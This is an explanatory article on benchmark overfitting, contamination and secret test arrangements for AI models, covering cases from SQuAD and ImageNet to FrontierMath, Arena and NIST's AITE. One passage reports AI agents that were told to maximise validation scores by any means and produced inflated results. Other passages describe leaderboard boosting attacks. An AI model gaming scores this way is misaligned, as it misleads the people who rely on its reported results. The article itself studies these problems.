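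F1 fell by 1.5 points on average on the new test, and 95% of the systems scored within 2.7 points of their old result. The top system, XLNet, stayed first. A 10-point lead on the old test shrank to about 9.2 points on the new one, which is consistent with overfitting. XLNet lost 2.7 points, while a much weaker system lost 0.7. But members of the research team, who had never tuned anything to the leaderboard, also lost 2.7 points when they answered a sample of the questions. Slightly harder or less consistent questions would explain both losses. Miller and colleagues could not calculate error margins for the old scores, because Stanford releases only averages.

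Scores on SQuAD's public development set held up almost as well, although teams had tuned on it for years. They closely matched the hidden test scores for all but three systems, whose developers had trained on the development set. Keeping the test set hidden therefore made little difference for most teams, but it exposed the few that had trained on the public answers.

Changing the type of text lowered scores far more than years of reusing the test set did. The systems' scores fell by an average of 3.8 points on questions about newspaper articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews, while the human volunteers' scores fell by at most 3.0.

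### Tuning on the test set on purpose

All these studies are based on what teams had already done. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) produced the overfitting themselves. They trained 36,000 models on two image datasets and three GLUE tasks, using eight model designs per dataset. For each design, they tried 30 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and picked the best combination once by validation score and once by test score. They repeated this 30 times with different splits of the data.

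Choosing by test score raised the reported accuracy by between 0.1 and 2.8 points on average, depending on the design and dataset. In 35 of the 40 cases, this was less than the variation between repeats. When every design had the same advantage, the winner never changed, and only two pairs of adjacent designs swapped places. But when one design was tuned on the test set and its rivals were not, it overtook at least one rival in 18 of the 40 cases. Unequal access to test scores therefore distorted the ranking much more than overfitting that every design shared, which supports a submission limit that applies to everyone. However, random search is a weak way to exploit a test set, because it doesn't use earlier scores to choose the next attempt.

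### Why the overfitting has been mild

One explanation is that competing systems make similar mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet systems in pairs. On average, both systems were right or both were wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their errors had been unrelated. Systems this similar give a team fewer chances to get a high score by luck.

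Mania and colleagues also calculated how much this similarity helps. For 50,000 images and systems of typical accuracy, the standard guarantee is that the scores of about 257,000 systems will be within 1 point of their true accuracy, provided that teams choose all the systems in advance. The observed similarity raises that number about fourfold. When teams choose systems based on earlier scores, the benefit depends on how similar all the systems they might have submitted are, which nobody can observe. The similarity is well documented for image systems, but there is little evidence of how much it prevents overfitting.

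Another explanation is that teams act only on clear gains, as if the Ladder were running. Recht and colleagues found little in their data to favour this explanation over the idea that teams choose from a limited range of systems. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) provides more direct evidence from AI agents that developed models for eight datasets. Some agents saw exact validation scores, and others learned only whether each new model had beaten their previous best. The second group did as well or better. The agents evidently didn't need to see small differences in score, but this doesn't show that human researchers ignore them.

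This protection may also be weaker on leaderboards that report many scores. A system that sets no overall record can still be the best at coding, or at some mix of coding and mathematics, so more submissions count as clear gains. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) proved that the test size needed can then grow with the square root of the number of submissions instead of its logarithm. If submissions rise from 100 to 10,000, the logarithm doubles while the square root increases tenfold.

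They also used a version of the boosting attack on copies of four language-model benchmarks, under two leaderboard rules. Under the first rule, the leaderboard revealed only new records in the overall score. Under the second, it revealed a submission's separate task scores unless an earlier submission had been at least as good on every task. The attacker took first place without deserving it in 49% of trials under the first rule and 95% under the second. Most of these attacks used 32,768 submissions, so they demonstrate a weakness in the leaderboards rather than how ordinary developers behave.

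Bertran and colleagues tested a further explanation, that successful methods are simple enough to fit in a very short description. They gave a fresh agent the training data and a summary of the first agent's method in at most 32 tokens, about a line of text, and it largely reproduced the first agent's results. A summary that short can hold little information about the quirks of thousands of validation examples. They then gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 recorded improvements, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on held-out data. These false gains disappeared when a fresh agent worked from the short summary.

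Test set size is the explanation with the most direct support. Most of the Kaggle contests with suspicious gaps had tiny test sets, and the experiment by Fregonara and colleagues fits this pattern. Choosing by test score added an average of 0.12 points on CIFAR-10, where they had 60,000 images to divide up, and 1.8 points on GLUE's RTE task, where they had 2,767 examples. Part of that difference may be because the CIFAR-10 systems were closer to perfect, which leaves less room for luck.

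### Teams that did chase the leaderboard

In a Kaggle contest on detecting the Higgs boson, with nearly 2,000 participants, Lubos Motl's team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth on the private one. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) attributes the drop to overfitting, because the team said it had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score.

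A similar check on MS MARCO's document-ranking leaderboard was less conclusive. *MS MARCO* (2021) reports that the public leaderboard's top entry would be expected to come third or fourth on 45 private queries scored with the same kind of labels, but 45 queries are too few to distinguish overfitting from chance.

The best-known breach of a submission limit involved ImageNet's hidden test set, which was separate from the public validation set that Recht and colleagues rebuilt. ImageNet (2015) announced that a team from Baidu, the Chinese search company, had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015. The limit of two submissions a week allowed about 48 in that time. The team made more than 40 of its submissions within five days in March.

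Baidu had reported an error rate of 4.58%, compared with 4.8% for Google and 4.94% for Microsoft, according to The Register (2015). In a letter quoted by AIwire (2015), team leader Ren Wu argued that the submission limit applied to each person, so the paper's five authors could have made about 260 submissions. That does not explain why five authors needed 30 accounts. Baidu apologised, and Netimperative reported that the organisers banned the company from similar challenges for a year.

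The breach made the comparison unfair, and we can roughly estimate how much it could have inflated Baidu's score. The test set had 100,000 images, so an error rate of 4.6% has a standard error of about 0.07 points. If Baidu had submitted 200 equally good systems with unrelated errors, the luckiest would have looked about 0.18 points better than it was, which is nearly Baidu's whole lead over Google. Its systems probably shared most of their errors, which would make the gain from picking the luckiest much smaller. But a team that also used each score to design its next system could have gained more.

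### Freshly written questions for language models

The reassuring replications concern systems from 2020 or earlier, which developers mostly trained on data prepared for the task. Developers now train language models on huge collections of web text that may contain the test, so a high score can come from contamination even if the developers never looked at a leaderboard.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, tested for overfitting with a new version of GSM8k, a public set of school mathematics problems. People wrote its 1,205 problems without using AI. The researchers also checked the difficulty more directly than was done in the ImageNet replication. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, volunteers solved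 an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones, so the new set was probably no harder.

Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8k. The Phi and Mistral families scored lower on the new problems at almost every size, while the leading models of the time scored about the same on both sets. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k problems tended to have larger drops, which suggests partial memorisation. But even the affected models could solve new problems. Phi-2, for example, scored 6 points lower but still answered more than half of them correctly.

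Those models date from mid-2024 or earlier, but there is similar evidence for newer ones. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 correctly guessed missing parts of established benchmark questions much more often than missing parts of newly generated ones. This is evidence that the models had seen the established questions, but not that their scores were inflated, since they might have solved those questions anyway.

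*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that, across 20 benchmarks, some base models (models not yet trained further to become assistants) could reproduce whole test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. When the researchers gave no credit for these questions, some models' scores fell substantially and their ranking changed. This correction also removes credit for questions a model could have solved without having memorized them, so the adjusted ranking is not necessarily right.

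The older result therefore still holds for ordinary tuning against test or validation scores, which again caused little overfitting and hardly changed the rankings in the 2026 experiments. The result does not extend to public tests of language models, because contamination affects some models much more than others. An unequal advantage can change the rankings even when an equal one would not, as with the designs that Fregonara and colleagues tuned on the test set without doing the same for rival designs.

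## Hidden tests for commercial AI models

SQuAD's organisers run each team's program themselves, but the companies that make today's leading AI models do not hand over their models. They sell access through an API, an interface that takes in a customer's text and returns the model's answer, so anyone testing a model has to send the questions to the company.

A public test does not avoid this problem, because it will probably end up in the web text used for training, along with papers and forum posts that discuss its answers.

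### Contamination and adaptive overfitting

Contamination and adaptive overfitting both inflate scores. A model trained on saved test questions and their answers can do well on its first attempt, without any earlier scores, so a submission cap does little against contamination. Adaptive overfitting requires only scores, as in the boosting attack, so a promise to delete the questions does nothing to prevent it. New questions protect against both, but only until the referee has used them.

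Four programmes have handled the problem differently. ARC Prize, a nonprofit, tests models on abstract puzzles. Epoch AI, a research organisation, runs FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. Arena, previously called LMArena and Chatbot Arena, asks visitors to its website to vote on models' answers. The Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) is a new testing service from NIST.

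| Test | Who holds the test data | Who runs the model | Who could cheat, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize, private set | ARC Prize and a few trusted parties | Kaggle | An insider, by leaking tasks |
| ARC Prize, semi-private set | ARC Prize, which sends the tasks to each company | The company | The company, by keeping the tasks |
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI, with OpenAI holding a large part | Usually the company, at Epoch AI's request | OpenAI, by training on problems it owns |
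| Arena | Nobody in advance, since visitors write the prompts | The company | A company, by testing many variants and publishing the best |
| AITE | NIST, for the data's owner | NIST | A data owner, by entering a model trained on its own test |

### ARC Prize's three sets of tasks

In the first two versions of ARC Prize's test, each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids related by an unstated rule, and the model has to apply the rule to a new grid. In the third version, ARC-AGI-3, the puzzles are small interactive games, and the model has to discover the rules and the goal.

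Anyone can download the public tasks. An annual Kaggle competition ranks entrants' programs by their scores on the private set, and the programs run without internet access. This is the safest of the three arrangements, but it excludes any company that won't hand over its model. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best competition entry of 2025 scored only 24% on ARC-AGI-2.

ARC Prize tests commercial models on the semi-private set. It sends the tasks to the company's API under an agreement that the company will not retain them, but acknowledges that some may leak over time. It therefore publishes a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year. It accepts commercial APIs only from companies with more than $10 million in monthly revenue, on the theory that paying customers give them a reason to build models that do more than pass benchmarks.

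Another safeguard is to compare each model's public and semi-private scores. A model that has memorised the public tasks should do better on them than on the semi-private ones, after allowing for any difference in difficulty. The two ARC-AGI-2 sets are about equally hard, so ARC Prize verifies an outside submission only if its scores on them are within 3 percentage points of each other. ARC Prize also treats a gap that narrows over time as a possible sign that the semi-private tasks have leaked. A small gap can mean that the model memorised both sets or neither. It can also mean that the model scores close to 100% on both, which leaves little room for a difference.

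Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported that in May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the semi-private games and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. Later that year, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra, at a cost of $26,000. The testing policy caps a semi-private run at $10,000.

OpenAI itself announced a score of 99.9%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the difference to the harness, the software that gives the model its tasks and manages its memory. With ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other harness uses the developer's own features to preserve the model's reasoning between requests. Hiding the games did not make the two scores comparable, because each test ran the model differently.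 ARC Prize now publishes results for the two harnesses separately.

The 2026 competition closed to submissions on 2 November, and ARC Prize scheduled the results for 4 December.

### FrontierMath and OpenAI's access

A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and some take days. Every problem has an answer that a program can check. Epoch AI normally sends the problems to a model, lets it run Python code, and scores the answers.

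OpenAI paid for most of FrontierMath, a benchmark used to test its own models. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and has the solutions to all except a holdout set of 50. The holdout set was not yet finished, and OpenAI would receive its questions but not its solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about this arrangement. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement, and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. OpenAI tested o3 on FrontierMath itself, without Epoch AI's involvement.

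Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI wrote, in a reply published with *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that OpenAI had a "verbal agreement" with Epoch AI not to train on the material. The economist Paul Romer objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that OpenAI would own and see even the holdout questions. A company that has the questions can pay mathematicians to solve them, so withholding the solutions makes cheating more expensive but does not prevent it.

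Epoch AI withheld more of Tier 4, an extra set of especially difficult problems. In the version used until June 2026, OpenAI had the questions and solutions for 28 of the 48 private problems, and Epoch AI withheld both for the other 20. If this access had helped OpenAI's models, they should have done better on those 28 problems than on the other 20. The table combines results from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

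| Model | Problem set | Score where OpenAI had the solutions | Score where it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

Epoch AI saw no evidence of overfitting in GPT-5.2 Pro's result, since the model scored higher on the held-out Tier 4 problems than on those OpenAI can see. But if the two groups were equally hard, chance would produce such a large gap only about 3% of the time. The held-out problems are therefore probably easier, which could hide a benefit from OpenAI's access to the others. In Tiers 1–3 the model scored higher on the problems OpenAI can see, but the standard error of the gap is about 7.6 points, so even a real advantage of 10 points would usually go undetected. A better check would be to give both groups of problems to other companies'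 models. If OpenAI's models had an unusually large lead on the problems OpenAI can see, a difference in difficulty could not easily explain it.

The held-out Tier 4 questions have also passed through OpenAI's servers. After technical trouble with the API, Epoch AI tested GPT-5.2 Pro by typing the problems into the ChatGPT website. If a model's weights are public, the referee can choose where to run it, so the questions need not reach the developer. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* notes that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek was run on another firm's servers "for data security".

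Secrecy probably also let errors persist. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. OpenAI still has exclusive access to some of them.

FrontierMath is now close to saturation. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4. According to The Next Web, Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's announcement and found that the company had changed five figures after publication. One change lowered the FrontierMath score of a competitor, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, from 87.8% to 78%.

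In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduced a test that has no secret answers, because its 68 questions, posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, were still open in August. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. With one attempt and $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and four other models solved none. Astra solved three more when given more attempts, some with larger budgets, but Epoch AI reported these solutions separately and left the official score at 3%. Once solutions start to appear in training data, Epoch AI can compare models on only the problems that nobody had solved before the models' training ended. Such a test is hard to contaminate at first, but it is of little use for ranking models while nearly all of them score zero.

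### Arena and the private testing of variants

Arena has no fixed test set. A visitor enters any request, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model i a strength πᵢ such that

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

The published score is a logarithm of this strength. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests, ignoring ties, and one that leads by 20 points should win about 53%.

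Visitors keep writing new prompts, which makes memorisation harder, but companies can gain an advantage in other ways. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied records of about two million contests among 243 models from 42 developers. They also collected 5,800 contests from Arena between January and March 2025 to see which companies were testing unreleased models under false names. They counted 27 such models from Meta, just before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google, but none from academic laboratories. Because Arena did not require companies to publish these scores, a company could test many variants and release the one that did best.

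Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names to see how much two attempts could differ. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Companies also receive the prompts that visitors send to their models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. Some of this data could help directly in later contests, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. The researchers trained a small model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data and compared it with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 Arena prompts. Its win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture, while its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test,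 fell slightly from 66.5% to 65.9%. Training on Arena data had evidently adapted the model to Arena's prompts, but a language model judged these comparisons, so they do not show how many Arena points the model would gain from human voters.

Arena disputed much of this, replying that any developer may test as many variants as capacity allows, that it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024, and that the scores of the two identical copies were within each other's margins of error. It also objected that Singh and colleagues had arbitrarily chosen the spread of scores in their simulation of the benefit of testing many variants. The paper reports that benefit inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 for twenty in another. Arena estimated the benefit at 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it disappears as new votes arrive.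 Neither side is neutral, since several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena.

### How much the best of several equal variants gains

Suppose a company tests N equally good variants. Each receives v votes against opponents of the same strength whose scores are already well established. The variant's share of wins then has a standard error of 0.5/√v. Near 50%, one percentage point in that share is worth about 7 points of Arena score, so

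standard error of the score ≈ 347 / √v

With 1,000 votes, the standard error is 11 points, which gives a 95% margin of about ±22. The margins for the two identical copies were similar. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of N errors averages m standard errors above zero, where m depends only on N. Multiplying m by the standard error gives the expected inflation of the published score.

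| Variants tested | m | Inflation with 1,000 votes each | Inflation with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

If a company tests 27 equally good variants with 1,000 votes each and publishes only the highest score, that score would be about 22 points too high. The excess grows slowly with the number of variants because the company submits them all at once and doesn't use one variant's score to design the next variant.

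Arena's estimate of 11 points is close to the 14 in the table. For ten equal variants to gain 100 points by luck, the standard error would have to be 65 points, about six times its value with 1,000 votes, so Arena is more convincing about the size of the effect. But its point that the two identical copies differed only by chance does not answer the complaint, because a company exploits chance differences when it publishes the higher score.

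New votes reduce the inflation gradually. If Arena combines the original 1,000 votes with 2,000 new ones, only a third of the votes come from the selected test, and 22 points of inflation shrink to about 7. If the variants differ in quality, the company can pick the one that voters prefer, and this gain lasts. Arena regards that as a benefit because it helps companies find their best model, but a developer with fewer attempts gains less from it.

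Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on 30 April 2026, still allows a company to test several unreleased variants and withdraw them. Arena sends the company the results privately and shares the conversation data. It lists a model only after at least 1,000 votes, and marks the score as preliminary until enough votes have arrived since the model's release. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every variant's score and to set a fixed limit on variants, for example three at a time. The current rules require neither, but Arena now keeps a public list of retired models, which they had also requested.

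### AITE, a neutral testbed

NIST launched AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) on 24 July as a neutral third party between the owners of test data and the owners of models (NIST, 2026). A data provider supplies a dataset that nobody else has and a task to perform on it, and a model provider supplies the model. NIST then runs the model on the data in its own closed environment. NIST says it protects the data and the model as "controlled unclassified information", a US government category for sensitive material that is not classified.

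NIST's *AITE Overview* describes three tests, and NIST's *AITE Test Results* gives the first scores. Lower is better on all three.

| Test | What the model has to judge | Test items | Metric | Score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots (tiny structures that trap electrons) | Whether a measurement shows no dot, one or two | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 (0.24–0.30) |
| Human genome | Whether all the listed genetic variants are correct | 10,000 | Average error rate | 0.561 (0.549–0.572) |
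| Public safety | Whether three video frames show an emergency | 3,000 | Weighted error cost | 0.069 (0.031–0.104) |

All the scores are for "Example Model 1", an open-source model released in autumn 2025. On the genome test it did worse than guessing, which would give an average error rate of 0.5. NIST scheduled the evaluation period to begin in August 2026. In mid-August the results page still listed only the example model, and no results from an outside developer are known to have appeared since.

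AITE has an advantage over Arena because NIST posts the results of every submitted system with the name of the organisation behind it, so a company that entered 27 variants could not hide 26 of the scores. But taking part is voluntary, and because the example model is open-source, it is still unclear whether companies will entrust NIST with secret weights. The first phase will also accept very few additional tests and models. Finally, an organisation that supplied a test could enter a model trained on the same data, so NIST would need to bar organisations from competing on their own tests, or at least label such results.

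### Keeping both the model and the test secret

Secure hardware could reduce the need to trust a referee's staff. Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a protected area whose memory even the machine's operator cannot read. A test would work like this:

1. The model owner and the test owner inspect the scoring program and agree to use it.
2. The enclave loads the program, and the chip signs a digital fingerprint of it with a key that the manufacturer built in.
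3. Both owners check the signature, then send the model and the questions in encrypted form, with keys that only this enclave receives.
4. The enclave runs the model on the questions and releases nothing but the score.

Both owners then have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the referee. Security researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from enclaves, for example by measuring how long operations take. The largest models also run on many processors, and every processor and connection between them has to be protected. Even a perfect enclave releases a score, so the referee still has to limit submissions to prevent adaptive overfitting.

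The fingerprint method can also identify which model took the test, but not which model customers later receive. Singh and colleagues raised the concern that the version on Arena's leaderboard might differ from the one the company sells. To rule that out, the company would have to serve its customers from enclaves as well, or let a referee repeat part of the test through the public API, which would reveal those questions to the company.

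Cryptography can keep both the test questions and the model's weights secret without special chips. With homomorphic encryption, a computer calculates directly on encrypted data and returns an encrypted result. With secure multi-party computation, two parties jointly calculate a result without showing each other their inputs. Both methods make models so much more expensive to run that they are impractical for the largest ones. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove that an answer came from a particular model without revealing the weights, but the company normally still has to see the question.

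Epoch AI found two faulty Tier 4 problems while it was evaluating GPT-5.2 Pro. If an enclave released only a score, nobody could notice that an answer marked wrong was right. The owners could agree to show a few questions and answers to an auditor, but they would then have to trust one more person.

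## What a consistent score does not show

A referee can keep a test secret, run every system in the same way, and still publish a misleading score. A test is consistent if it measures every system with the same questions and scoring program. It is reliable if repeating it with fresh questions of the same kind, or with new raters, gives about the same result. A consistent and reliable test can still be invalid, meaning that its score doesn't measure the ability people think it measures.

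Suppose all the legitimate messages in the spam-filter example came from one company, whose mail program adds the same footer to every message. A filter that only looks for the footer would sort all 1,000 test messages correctly, and it would score 100% again on a second hidden sample from the same collection. The score is consistent, but the filter would mark legitimate messages from outside the company as spam. Hiding the test messages doesn't help, because the filter learned about the footer from the training messages.

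Church and Hestness borrowed the terms reliability and validity from psychology. They credit language researchers with making results more reproducible by sharing code and data, but add that reproducibility is "far from reliability and validity". They also report that the speech researcher Jack Godfrey saw a large gap between systems' results in academic evaluations and their results on the tasks that government and industry sponsors cared about.

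### Answering inference questions from half the input

Some well-known language tests contained clues much like the footer. In inference tasks such as GLUE's MNLI, a sentence called the hypothesis is judged against a given sentence called the premise. To build the datasets SNLI and MultiNLI (the source of MNLI), researchers showed online workers a premise and asked for one hypothesis that follows from it, one that contradicts it and one that does neither. For the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock", SNLI has these three hypotheses.

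| Instruction | Hypothesis | Typical clue |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely true | "There are at least three people on a loading dock." | A vaguer number |
| Might be true | "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family." | An added purpose |
| Definitely not true | "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." | A negation |

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It never saw the premises, so it could not judge whether the hypotheses followed from them. They then retrained three strong inference systems and scored them separately on the "hard" examples, which the simple classifier had got wrong. The table shows the accuracy of the best of the three.

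| Test set | Most common label | Hypothesis only | Best system, all examples | Best system, hard examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 86.5% | 72.7% |
| MultiNLI, same kinds of text as in training | 35.4% | 53.9% | 77.0% | 64.1% |
| MultiNLI, other kinds of text | 35.2% | 52.3% | 76.5% | 64.4% |

The workers' habits left patterns in the data that Gururangan and colleagues call annotation artefacts. Some may have come from the instructions, where the sample answer turned two dogs in a field into "animals outdoors". Both words became strong signs of a true hypothesis in SNLI. Length was also a clue, as half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words and punctuation marks in total were "might be true" ones. GLUE kept MNLI's test answers private, but this did not stop systems from using such patterns, because they could learn them from the public training data.

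Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the systems relied heavily on artefacts, but the systems must also have used the premise. A system that had learned only the simple classifier's clues would have failed on nearly all the hard examples, and the best system got 64% to 73% of them right. The three systems also ranked in the same order on the hard examples as on the full tests, so the artefacts inflated the scores without changing which system was best.

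The problem was common. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites a study in which a system that saw only the hypotheses did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten inference datasets. Removing the easy examples can create new clues. If organisers delete every contradiction that contains "no", the word then signals that a hypothesis is not a contradiction.

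Multiple-choice tests for current language models have a similar weakness. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that a model given only the answer options scored 51% on MMMU Pro, a test of questions about images. Guessing among the ten options would give about 10%. But a model that can use such a shortcut may not need it when it sees the whole question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examined the written reasoning of models that saw only the options and found both shallow tricks and less problematic strategies. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) compared 27 models on 15 tests and found that multiple choice remained a good guide to performance if the models reasoned before they saw the options.

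### Misleading sentences in SQuAD

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested whether SQuAD systems understood a paragraph or just looked for a sentence that resembled the question. They added one misleading sentence to the end of each paragraph. For the question "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?", whose answer is Prague, the method works like this:

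1. Change names, numbers and other key words in the question, for example "Tesla" to "Tadakatsu" and "1880" to "1881".
2. Pick a false answer of the same type as the true one, such as "Chicago".
3. Combine the two into a statement: "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881."
4. Have online workers correct the grammar and reject any sentence that contradicts the true answer.

The workers produced up to five versions of each sentence. The table compares average F1 scores when the researchers added a random version and when they added the version that lowered the score most.

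| Who answered | Original paragraph | Random version | Most harmful version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 published systems | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| Online workers | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

The random version gives the fairer comparison, because choosing the worst of five results also counts people's ordinary mistakes. It lowered the systems' scores by about 29 points and the workers' by 3.4. The ranking also changed. One version of ReasoNet led a version of Mnemonic Reader by 2.6 points on the original paragraphs but trailed it by 7.2 on the most harmful altered ones. By contrast, when Miller and colleagues wrote ordinary new questions for SQuAD, the best system stayed first.

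Ordinary Wikipedia paragraphs seldom end with a sentence designed to mislead. SQuAD's score may therefore be a valid measure of how well a system answers questions about ordinary paragraphs but a poor measure of reading comprehension in general. The harder SQuAD 2.0 didn't resolve this doubt, because systems had long outscored people on it too by the time Bowman and Dahl reviewed the field in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021).

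### How systems passed GLUE's human baseline

The best GLUE score rose from 70.0 at the launch in 2018 to 88.4 in early July 2019, 1.3 points above the human baseline of 87.1. This does not show that computers understood English better than people do, because the baseline was modest. For *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) hired online workers and gave them brief instructions and 20 practice examples per task. They excluded only workers who got fewer than 65% of these right. Five workers then labelled each of up to 500 test examples per task, and the majority answer counted as the human answer.

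On QQP, a test of whether two Quora questions mean the same thing, the workers' F1 was 59.5, while the language model BERT scored 72.1. Nangia and Bowman found it hard to write short instructions that matched the official labels, whereas BERT could learn the labelling habits from 364,000 training examples. BERT's lead therefore probably reflects its knowledge of those habits more than its understanding of the questions. Across GLUE, on examples where all five workers agreed, people averaged 93.7 and BERT 83.5, a wider gap than on the full test.

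The average also does not show how much results differed between tasks. According to Wang and colleagues, the leading system of July 2019 beat the human estimate on only four of the nine tasks. Much of the late progress came on WNLI, the pronoun task with 146 test examples, where a method of generating extra training data had raised the best accuracy from 65.1% to 90.4%. That gain raises the GLUE average by 2.8 points, more than twice the system's overall lead over the human estimate.

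The best systems looked weaker on GLUE's diagnostic set, where they scored 0.42, compared with 0.80 for people, and did no better than chance on some features of language. The set revealed these weaknesses, but a team could ignore it and still take first place.

### SuperGLUE and saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score too close to the ceiling to be told apart. Wang and colleagues released SuperGLUE in May 2019 because GLUE was nearly saturated. They received about 30 task proposals and dropped those with unsuitable licences or complicated formats, and those that were too easy for BERT or too hard for untrained people. Eight tasks remained, including two from GLUE. Their best baseline system scored 71.5, against 89.8 for people.

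The gap lasted about twenty months, until Microsoft announced in January 2021 that its DeBERTa model had passed the human baseline, with a score that *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) gives as 90.3. The half-point lead was too small to mean much. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) notes that some of the human scores came from random samples of 100 test examples. At 90% accuracy, a score from such a sample has a standard error of 3 points. If all eight baselines were that uncertain, the human average would have a standard error of about 1.1 points, twice DeBERTa's lead.

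The harder successor thus let researchers rank systems again, but only briefly. Bowman and Dahl considered all eight of its tasks effectively saturated by 2021.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation in 60 language-model benchmarks. Let s₁ and s₅ be the best and fifth-best scores, and SE the standard error of the difference between them. Then

saturation index = e^(−((s₁ − s₅) / SE)²)

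An index near 1 means the top five systems are practically tied. Twenty-nine of the benchmarks had an index of at least 0.7, which the study counts as high.

That number depends on a debatable choice. To stop very large tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculate SE as if a test with n questions had only √n questions. Suppose the top scores on a 10,000-question test are 90% and 88%. Their formula gives an index of 0.82, but using all 10,000 questions makes the gap 4.5 standard errors and the index practically zero. When they repeated the analysis with n instead of √n, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five, although the order from most to least saturated changed little.

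Private test data made no measurable difference to saturation, though only four of the 60 benchmarks had it, too few for a firm conclusion. The result is plausible because scores can still rise as systems improve, even when keeping the data private prevents memorisation.

### Labels, sample size and bias

Bowman (who had worked on both GLUE and SuperGLUE) and Dahl proposed four criteria for a benchmark. A clearly higher score should be strong evidence of greater ability, the labels should be correct and unambiguous, the test should be able to detect any difference that matters, and it should discourage socially biased systems. They believed no benchmark for a difficult, broad language task met all four.

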